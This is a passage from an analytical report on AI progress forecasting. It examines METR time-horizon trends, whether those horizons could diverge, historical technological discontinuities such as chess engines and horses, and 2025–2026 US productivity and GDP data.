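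*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles and cautions that the curve is a convenient shape, not a theory of how reasoning breaks down on harder problems. This matters most for very long tasks, where there are no results to check the curve against.

### The case for an infinite horizon

The 2025 paper mentions that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. A system's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a system succeeds on at least 60% of expert tasks at every length, its 50% horizon is infinite, though its 80% horizon may still be a few hours.

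A time horizon that doubles every four months is still finite on any given date, so an exponential trend never reaches the point where AI can do expert tasks of any length. If someone builds a system that can, the horizon must have grown faster than any exponential by then. Forecasters call such growth "superexponential".

The argument is partly circular because it assumes that current progress will lead to an AI that can do tasks of any length. Someone who trusted the exponential trend could instead conclude that present methods will never produce one. A superintelligence might also have a finite horizon of, say, a million years.

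The distinction may not matter much in practice, because exponential growth soon takes the horizon past the longest time a person could work. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months passes a working year (2,000 hours) in less than two years, a 40-year career in a little over three, and a thousand years of work in less than five.

### Steady skill and a diverging horizon

A time horizon can become infinite without a sudden jump in ability. Suppose longer tasks are harder, but each extra hour adds less difficulty than the one before, since someone who can manage a ten-week project can probably manage an eleven-week one. For example, let the difficulty of a task of *t* hours be 100*t*/(*t* + 10), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. Suppose also that a system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty, and that its ability rises by 10 points a year.

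| Year | Ability | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 60 | 15 hours |
| 2 | 70 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 80 | 40 hours |
| 4 | 90 | 90 hours |
| 5 | 100 | infinite |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, including year 5, but a researcher who had only the last column would report an infinitely large discontinuity.

Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale with short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

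Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than today's. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond a day, horizons will rise sharply when systems reach that stretch, but they will stall if difficulty starts to rise more steeply. Neither outcome would mean that AI progress had sped up or slowed down.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection. He argues that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but no measure of AI capability has equal units like this, so a small step on a benchmark can be a large increase in capability, or the reverse. His objection also applies to the "ability" column above. An infinite horizon is therefore not evidence of a jump in skill, but it doesn't rule one out.

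### Errors in long tasks

Whether horizons will diverge depends on why AI agents fail at long tasks. Long tasks tend to involve harder ideas, so agents may lack the skill to do them. Long tasks also have more steps, so agents may make a mistake along the way even if they have the skill. Making the trading program faster is harder and takes longer than picking out a file name, so METR's horizon mixes the effects of difficulty and length.

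If agents fail because of occasional slips, more skill may never give them an infinite time horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant chance *h* per hour of making an error that it doesn't catch and that ruins the result. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is about e^(−*ht*), which falls to 50% at *t* = ln 2/*h*.

| Chance of a fatal error per hour | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
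| 1% | 22 hours | 69 hours |
| 0.5% | 45 hours | 139 hours |
| 0.1% | 223 hours | 693 hours |
| 0.01% | 2,231 hours | 6,931 hours |

The time horizon is finite as long as the error rate *h* is above zero. If developers halve *h* every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

METR's data don't fit a constant error rate very well. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and METR finds a bigger gap. Random errors should also make an agent succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. But on tasks of a little over two hours, which was GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome. If the attempts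 had been independent, with the success rates that task length predicts, the figure would have been about 60%.

Today's failures therefore seem to depend more on the task than on luck, which supports the view that enough skill would raise success on tasks of every length. But most of METR's tasks are short. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal random error per hour would fail only 8% of eight-hour tasks because of such errors, so they could be a minor problem in these data and still ruin most months-long projects.

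The error argument also assumes that the error rate stays constant throughout a project. Suppose it starts at 1% per hour and falls by a fiftieth of its value every hour, because the decisions that can sink a project come early and later mistakes are easier to catch. The chance of success never drops below about 61%, however long the task. The 50% horizon is therefore infinite and the 80% horizon is about 29 hours, even though the error rate never reaches zero. The error rate could also rise during a project if agents lose track of their earlier work as the project grows.

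If 2% of the tasks in a set are impossible as written, no system can succeed on 99% of them, so every system's 99% horizon is zero. This could be true even of a general superintelligence whose 50% horizon on the same tasks is infinite.

### Comparison with human reliability

People also make fatal errors, but METR's human times come only from successful attempts. In the 2025 paper, 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) at tasks from the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. An agent with a 50% success rate on those tasks might be as reliable as the professionals METR hired.

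An alternative is to compare the success rates of AI and people directly. Richard Ngo, whose definition the 2025 paper cites, calls a system a "one-month AGI" if it outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same task. A human-relative horizon would be the task length up to which the system is at least as likely to succeed as a person. It becomes infinite once the system succeeds more often than people at every task length, even if both are far from perfect.

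Suppose people fail 10% of tasks, regardless of length, because they misread the instructions, and also have a 0.5% chance of making a fatal error in each hour of work. Suppose also that an AI system always understands the instructions, and that its hourly error rate gradually falls.

| AI's chance of a fatal error per hour | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 hours | 21 hours |
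| 0.75% | 92 hours | 42 hours |
| 0.6% | 116 hours | 105 hours |
| 0.51% | 136 hours | about 1,050 hours |
| 0.5% | 139 hours | infinite |
| 0.4% | 173 hours | infinite |

When the error rate falls from 0.51% to 0.5%, the 50% horizon rises by only about three hours, but the human-relative horizon becomes infinite. In this case the infinite horizon reflects a real change, because people have lost their advantage on the longest tasks. For software, that is close to what this report calls the threshold. But the system's reliability barely changes when its ranking against people does.

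A human-relative horizon would be hard to measure because it requires knowing how often people succeed at very long tasks. The task set that METR introduced early in 2026 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. People working on a task for several months also depend on colleagues and on feedback from managers, so researchers would have to decide whether to compare the system with one person or a team.

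### The AI Futures parameter

The AI Futures Project's timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and when superintelligence will follow, represents this disagreement with a number, *d*, for how much easier or harder each doubling of the coding horizon is than the last. In the simplest case, where research otherwise continues at a steady pace, each doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before. Growth is exponential if *d* is 1 and slower than exponential if *d* is above 1. If *d* is below 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, *a*/(1 − *d*), where *a* is the length of the first.

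The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *d* | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 0.92 | 17 months | 28 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | never |
| 1.05 | 22 months | 50 months | never |

The model's dates depend heavily on *d*. In one version, changing *d* from its default of 0.92 to 1 delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a faster set of assumptions, changing *d* from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034.

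The main argument for a value below 1 is the one about infinite horizons. Another is that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. An agent that can carry out a one-week project might need only a little more skill to complete many such projects in a row, whereas going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks may require new abilities, such as planning.

This seems plausible for people. Employers give candidates a week's trial for a job that may last years, and the results are a reasonable guide. But AI agents can already pass many such trials and still can't do most of the jobs, so success on short tasks is a worse guide to how they will do on long ones than it is for people. A week-long benchmark task is also more like a work trial than a week at work, because it has clear instructions and automatic scoring. The horizon on METR's tasks could therefore start growing superexponentially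 well before agents can do long real-world projects.

### The 2026 measurements

METR had to replace its tasks repeatedly to keep up with AI progress. Early in 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The new set made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the two calculations covered mostly the same AI systems. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

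The new tasks soon became too easy as well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the leading 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

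The interval was so wide because the horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and the set had few tasks on which the best agents still failed that often. If an agent completed every task, there would be no failures to fit, and the estimated horizon would be infinite unless METR restricted the calculation. Running out of hard tasks could therefore produce the same result as a real divergence. METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

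METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

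The results were worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training by trial and error is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show.

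Two tests are too few to establish a separate trend for judgment, but they suggest that the 3.6-month doubling time applies to only part of a researcher's work. An AI agent could finish a month-long programming project and still be unable to choose which month-long project is worth doing. A general superintelligence would have to do both better than people.

### Reanalyses of the data

Two independent reanalyses of METR's data appeared in the autumn of 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, even when they are estimates or come from only a few attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference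 between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. If so, those tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR reports.

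Nguyen and Fithian kept the human times but changed the curve, letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. Their method predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method did, on all 12 of their measures. The largest corrections were for six older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in and around the range where difficulty barely rises with task length. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

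They also found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of the systems' *ability* almost perfectly once both are on the same scale, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. If difficulty levels off for very long tasks, a corrected horizon could rise sharply while ability stayed on its earlier trend.

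### Horizons on real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the time-horizon labels are wrong by a very large factor for the work that matters most. He compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own researchers use AI. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's measurements, he puts the leading 80% horizon on September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

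We should expect some gap, because real requests are often vague and depend on unwritten knowledge. The 80% standard makes the gap look larger, since some requests may be impossible. If at least a fifth of the requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would stay close to zero however good AI became. Comparing AI with employees given the same requests would remove this problem.

Even so, Naam's figures are good evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of how long an AI agent can replace an employee. His claim about slower growth is less secure because it relies on only four months of internal data, which he compares with an extrapolation instead of METR's own measurements.

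### Whether the trend is bending

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen since its first paper, but not steadily.

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Early 2026 set | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Early 2026 set | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 set | recent models | about 110 days |

The horizon grows faster now than it did before 2024. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in 74 months. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, that is another four and a half doublings in 17 months, which would have taken 28 months at the earlier pace. This is a change in the growth rate rather than a one-time jump, and it fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found in several other measures when reasoning models appeared in 2024.

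There is no clear sign of a second bend since then. The latest doubling time is slightly longer than the one METR reported early in the year, but the two estimates are based on different tasks. Automated AI research could shorten the doubling time again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI already speeds up research at one company.

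A gradual divergence would be hard to see at this stage. If each doubling since 2019 had taken 8% less time than the one before, then given the dates of GPT-2 and o3, the four and a half doublings from o3 to Astra should have taken about 14 months. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, they should have taken 16. They took about 17. The steady exponential fits slightly better, but a factor-of-two error in Astra's horizon would shift the comparison by more than three months, so the data can't distinguish the two.

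On the same assumptions, the accelerating curve would become infinite around the start of 2029. The steady exponential would then be at about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. To tell the two curves apart, METR would need tasks that take people years, and would have to start timing people on them well before 2029.

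## Past cases in which machines overtook people and animals

Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed an accelerating curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built a civilian steamship, the *Great Eastern*, that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger one. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve.

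### A search for jumps in technology

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts came across the *Great Eastern* while looking for discontinuities in 38 technological trends from 21 areas. They found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from readers, then looked for measures with enough historical data to calculate how far each new record ran ahead of its trend. According to AI Impacts, 20 of the 38 trends contained at least one jump worth ten years of earlier progress, and 15 contained one worth a hundred. Many of these trends were so short or noisy that a jump meant little. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including these:

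| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | about 500 |
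| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Whether a machine has overtaken an older method can depend on the measure used. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. At that rate, a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

On average, a trend had one of these very large, clear jumps about once every thousand years. At that rate, someone following ten trends for ten years would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing one. The rate could be too high, because AI Impacts (2019) was deliberately looking for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing cases. It could also be too low for modern technology, since most of the jumps happened after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years.

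The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* briefly examines 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those held up under closer study, 8% of the technologies would have had a large, clear jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. Both percentages count jumps at any time in a technology's recorded history, so the chance of a jump at one particular moment, such as the threshold, is much smaller unless something about that moment makes a jump likely.

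Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed that the fastest liners reached six years later. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the first crossing added sixteen years of gradual improvement to the speed record at once.

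An indicator that counts only fully automated work could jump at the threshold for the same reason, if machines had become very fast at everything except the last task. Such a jump could be predictable. Grace points out that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump of 1957, because a missile has to be very fast to cross an ocean. AI forecasters would likewise learn more from separate measures of each skill than from a combined record.

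Fifteen of the 38 trends also sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discoveries of the late 1980s. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in an AI indicator would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

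Measures of a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship, jumped far more often than other measures. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Some famous inventions had no clear effect on broader measures. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, probably raised the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day to a level the earlier trend would have reached 10 to 25 years later. Yet American cotton production grew about as fast before the gin as after it. GDP is much more like cotton production than ship size, so this is some evidence against a jump in GDP, though each of these inventions changed only a small part of the economy.

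### Chess

Chess has the best long-term record of machines overtaking people. Under the Elo formula, a machine's expected score against a person, counting a draw as half a win, is 10% when it is rated 382 points lower and 90% when it is rated 382 points higher (400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 382). A machine that gains 50 points a year takes about 15 years to cover the 764 points between these two levels.

| Years from equality | Machine's rating advantage | Machine's expected score |
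|---|---|---|
| −8 | −400 | 9% |
| −5 | −250 | 19% |
| −2 | −100 | 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +2 | +100 | 64% |
| +5 | +250 | 81% |
| +8 | +400 | 91% |

Andy Jones, one of Anthropic's first researchers, describes an even faster reversal in *Horses*, the text of a five-minute talk from 2025. He says that chess computers improved by 50 rating points a year, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 but lose 90% ten years later. These numbers are inconsistent, because ten years at 50 points a year would raise the computer's expected score from 10% to only 66%.

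The Swedish rating list supports his general point but not his dates. The table compares the top program on the list at the end of each year with a player rated 2851, Garry Kasparov's peak rating.

| Year | Top program's rating | Expected score against a 2851 player |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 2% |
| 1998 | 2460 | 10% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 20% |
| 2002 | 2759 | 37% |
| 2004 | 2800 | 43% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 57% |
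| 2008 | 3238 | 90% |
| 2020 | 3573 | 98% |

The reversal against the best human player did take ten years, but it started in 1998. An ordinary grandmaster rated 2600 was already about level with the top program in 2000. The reversal was faster than the formula's 15 years because programs gained almost 80 points a year in that decade, including 303 points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008. According to a passage that AI Impacts quotes, the average program on the list gained about 120 points when the testers introduced faster computers. Without those 120 points, the expected score for 2008 would be 82%.

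These percentages are also less certain than they look. The testers matched the list to human ratings in 2000, but otherwise the programs played only one another, and a program's lead over other programs may differ somewhat from its lead over people.

Actual matches suggest a slightly slower change. Kasparov beat the leading machine 2–0 in 1989 and 4–2 in 1996, then lost to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Deep Blue was a specialised machine, and one narrow win over six games doesn't show that it was the stronger player. In 2002 and 2003, Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken his title, drew three matches against programs that ran on ordinary computers. In 2005, Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, scored only half a point in six games against a machine called Hydra. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came that November, and Kramnik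 lost 4–2 to a commercial program in 2006. The machines went from clearly weaker to clearly stronger in about 16 years, close to what the formula gives for a gain of 50 points a year.

Chess programs' ratings rose fairly steadily as machines passed the best human. The top program gained about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and 48 a year from 2006 to 2020. The change was more obvious in match results, where machine wins replaced decades of human wins.

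Machines also take much less time to pass one chess player than to pass all of them. AI Impacts estimates that computers reached beginner level, a rating of about 800, by 1957, so they took about 49 years to go from there to passing the best players. They passed the professionals, whose ratings start at about 2200, between 1993 and 2006. A club that always hired the stronger player, human or program, would have replaced its professionals over those 13 years, starting with the weakest. This supports the argument that differences in human skill make the effects of competition more gradual, at least when machines improve at this pace.

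### Teams of people and engines

People remained useful in chess for some time after programs could beat them. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could consult any program they liked, and these teams of people and programs became known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The human partner didn't have to be a great player. An amateur team that understood chess software well won the first of these tournaments, ahead of grandmasters.

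The teams' advantage was smaller than this record suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate 850 team performances and about as many by programs alone from the same years. Teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances with the highest share of moves matching the stronger program's choices. But teams did slightly worse than programs in a ranking by average error size, largely because programs made few errors in one series of test matches, which allowed more thinking time than the freestyle tournaments.

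The human role in human-computer chess teams also changed. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) explains that once programs were strong enough, skill at chess predicted a team's results less well, and skill at choosing and adjusting programs mattered more. Machines then took over part of that work too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that combines up to ten versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. If one approach gets stuck, the program switches to another, and it plays better than AlphaZero alone. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing without human help came first, and the best centaur, or human-computer team, came third.

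It is hard to say exactly when humans stopped contributing to human-computer chess teams. To test whether a human helps, researchers have to compare the team with a program that has the same hardware and thinking time, and few tournaments allow this. *Modeling the Centaur* finds that even a much stronger program could, in principle, gain from a partner that plays like a human, because the partner's move is sometimes better. But the team has to recognise when that is the case, and in the study's simulations a trained network did so better than a chess expert.

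Machines surpassed people at playing chess around 2005, but a person working with a machine could still find better moves than the machine alone until perhaps ten years later. A company that tested only whether its AI beat its staff would have dismissed the staff too early. A general superintelligence would also be better at deciding when to consult a person, so this kind of teamwork should already have lost its value by the time one existed.

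### The human range in other tasks

Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, followed a similar path. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs had reached beginner level by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017, so they took at least 30 years to cross the human range. As in chess, much of the public surprise came from the last stage, when a program overtook the game's few famous players.

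Programs passed through the human range much faster in recognising objects in photographs. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. This is partly because even untrained people can recognise most objects, so the range is narrower than in chess or Go, where a beginner loses to a professional every time. The neural network AlexNet, whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest helped start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though the comparison is weak because that trend covered just two years.

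A gradual improvement over three years can look like a sudden jump in annual statistics. Recent AI systems have made large gains even faster. Scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, for example, rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in 14 months. The decades of progress in chess and Go are therefore a poor guide to how long people will have to adjust in other fields.

### Horses and engines

Andy Jones draws the same lesson from horses, arguing that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. He dates the steam engine to 1700 and says that engines got about 20% better every decade for the next 200 years, with no effect on horses for the first 120. The United States had 25 million horses in 1920, and that number later fell by 93%. Jones says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

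The fall was less sudden than these dates suggest. A loss of 93% would leave 1.75 million horses. If that was the number in 1950, after a 90% fall in twenty years, there were 17.5 million in 1930, so nearly a third of the horses had already gone during the 1920s. American farmers were also still giving up horses after 1950, so the fall between 1930 and 1950 was probably smaller than 90%. Even so, a decline over several decades is short compared with the two centuries of engine building before it.

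Steady improvement in engines may not explain why horses vanished so quickly. At 20% a decade, engines would have become 44% better in the twenty years when Jones says the horses vanished. That could have put nine out of ten horses out of work only if such a small improvement made almost all their jobs worth mechanising. Tractors and lorries, which mostly used petrol engines, probably improved much faster than the steam engines before them. If so, the case of horses resembles that of ocean liners, which lost their record to a different kind of machine, more than that of chess players, whom one steadily improving line of programs overtook.

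Demand for horses can collapse even if the economy's output barely grows. Suppose a farm spends $50,000 a year, including $10,000 on ten horses. A tractor that can do all their work costs $10,500 a year at first and $9,500 the year after. In the second year, the farmer replaces all ten horses with the tractor and saves $500, or 1% of total costs, so the farm can produce only about 1% more for the same money. Larger gains follow as tractors improve and the land that grew the horses' feed becomes available for other crops.

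Farms differed in size, soil and distance from a mechanic, so they switched from horses to engines at different times, and even the small savings were spread out. American income per person grew at its long-run rate of about 2% a year over the century in which engines replaced horses. The Depression and the Second World War make small effects hard to detect in the 1930s and 1940s, but a large permanent jump would still be visible.

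### After the machine is better

Jones's own job is a more recent example of the difference between output and demand for workers. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month at what he says is a thousandth of his cost.

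If the 80% applies to his colleagues too, people still answered about 800 questions a month, while the total number of answers rose nearly eightfold. Suppose a person's answer costs $10 and Claude's costs one cent. Spending on answers then fell from $40,000 a month to about $8,300. The same change therefore looks very different depending on the measure, since human work fell by 80%, spending fell by almost as much, and output rose by 670%. The extra answers were presumably worth less on average, because people ask a program things they wouldn't bother a colleague with. None of them would appear in GDP directly, because Anthropic produced them for its own use.

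Jones's account is one man's report, from a company whose staff had every reason to try the product. Answering questions was only part of his job, so he kept the job after losing that task. Even so, the change was strikingly fast. By his count, machines took decades to overtake horses and years to overtake chess masters, but only six months to overtake him at answering questions.

Professional chess, by contrast, became more popular after machines overtook people. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever, with large increases among the young, especially young women, and that the human world championship attracts bigger audiences than before. By then, chess programs had been better than every human for years, and anyone with a phone had one. In 2009, a program on an ordinary mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance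 rating of 2898, above Kasparov's peak, though it examined less than a ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue had.

Spectators want to see a contest between people, so a stronger machine is no substitute. The same may be true of other sports and some personal services, but a customer who needs a contract translated or a scan read is mostly paying for the result. Bigger audiences are only indirect evidence about employment, since most of the money may go to a few stars.

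Each of these cases involved a narrow range of work in a large economy. Even an unlimited supply of perfect chess moves could not have noticeably affected GDP, because hardly anyone's production depended on them. In the task model of growth theory, infinite productivity in work that takes up 0.1% of spending raises output by about 0.1% when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. The lack of a jump in GDP when machines surpassed Kasparov is therefore no evidence about what would happen if they surpassed people at the last task that limits production.

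In each case, people could also turn to other work. Chess players could teach, write or learn to manage programs, and Jones had the rest of his job. Horses come closest to a worker that machines outperform at nearly every task, and only a small number stayed in use, mostly for riding and racing. But people, not horses, owned the farms, spent the income and decided how many tractors to buy, and they could put the savings into work that still needed them. At the threshold, no such work would be left.

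## Capability and economic data from 2025 and 2026

No AI system outperforms people at every task, so data from 2025 and 2026 describe only the approach to the threshold. They can still show how an economy changes as machines pass leading humans in some fields. Four Federal Reserve economists reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They cite OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. But they conclude that AI's effects on economy-wide productivity appear small so far.

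### Output and productivity

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if the pace lasted a year. The annualised rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second. Over the four quarters, output grew by about 2.3%, a little more than the 2% that forecasters typically expect.

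The government first estimated third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4%, then raised the figure to 4.3% four weeks later. Most economists' estimates of AI's annual contribution to growth are smaller than that 0.9-point revision, so a single quarter can't confirm or refute them. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) compared the new figures with forecasts for the fourth quarter, which were already lower, at 2.9%.

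The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the most since 2020, or 1.2% in three months. At the long-run rate of 2.2% a year, that would have taken between six and seven months. By AI Impacts' formula, the discontinuity is therefore about 0.3 years, far below the ten years needed for a substantial one.

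| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, when it grew 1.5% a year. If that rate had continued, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. But the new rate is almost the same as the average since 1947, so the slower period was unusual. The faster growth began nearly three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

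### Building AI and using AI

AI can raise GDP through investment in data centres and computers, and by helping workers produce more per hour. Most of the visible effect so far comes from the investment, but only the productivity gain results from what AI can do.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annualised rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, according to the government's first estimate. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%, and spending on software at 9.6%. Home building shrank, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. Planned investment in data centres has passed $1 trillion, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), in which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarises a Federal Reserve paper.

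Much of this money leaves the country. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $70 million of it on imported chips and $30 million on American builders. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $30 million, because statisticians subtract imports. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, trade took 3.3 percentage points off growth, while consumer spending added 2.5. Chips were only part of the surge in imports, and exports also fell.

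Construction also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If companies spend $300 billion on data centres one year and $400 billion the next, the extra $100 billion adds to growth in the second year. Spending $400 billion again in the third year adds nothing to growth. A worker who becomes 10% more productive by using AI, however, stays 10% more productive. Data from a year when investment levelled off would therefore be more informative than data from the boom.

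Output per hour doesn't separate the two effects cleanly either. It rises when workers have more machines, even if nobody has found a better way to use them. Total factor productivity corrects for the extra machines, but the quarterly release doesn't include it.

### The Federal Reserve paper

Carollo and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 but completed most of the analysis in June. It is a staff paper, so its conclusions are theirs and not the Federal Reserve's.

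#### Adoption

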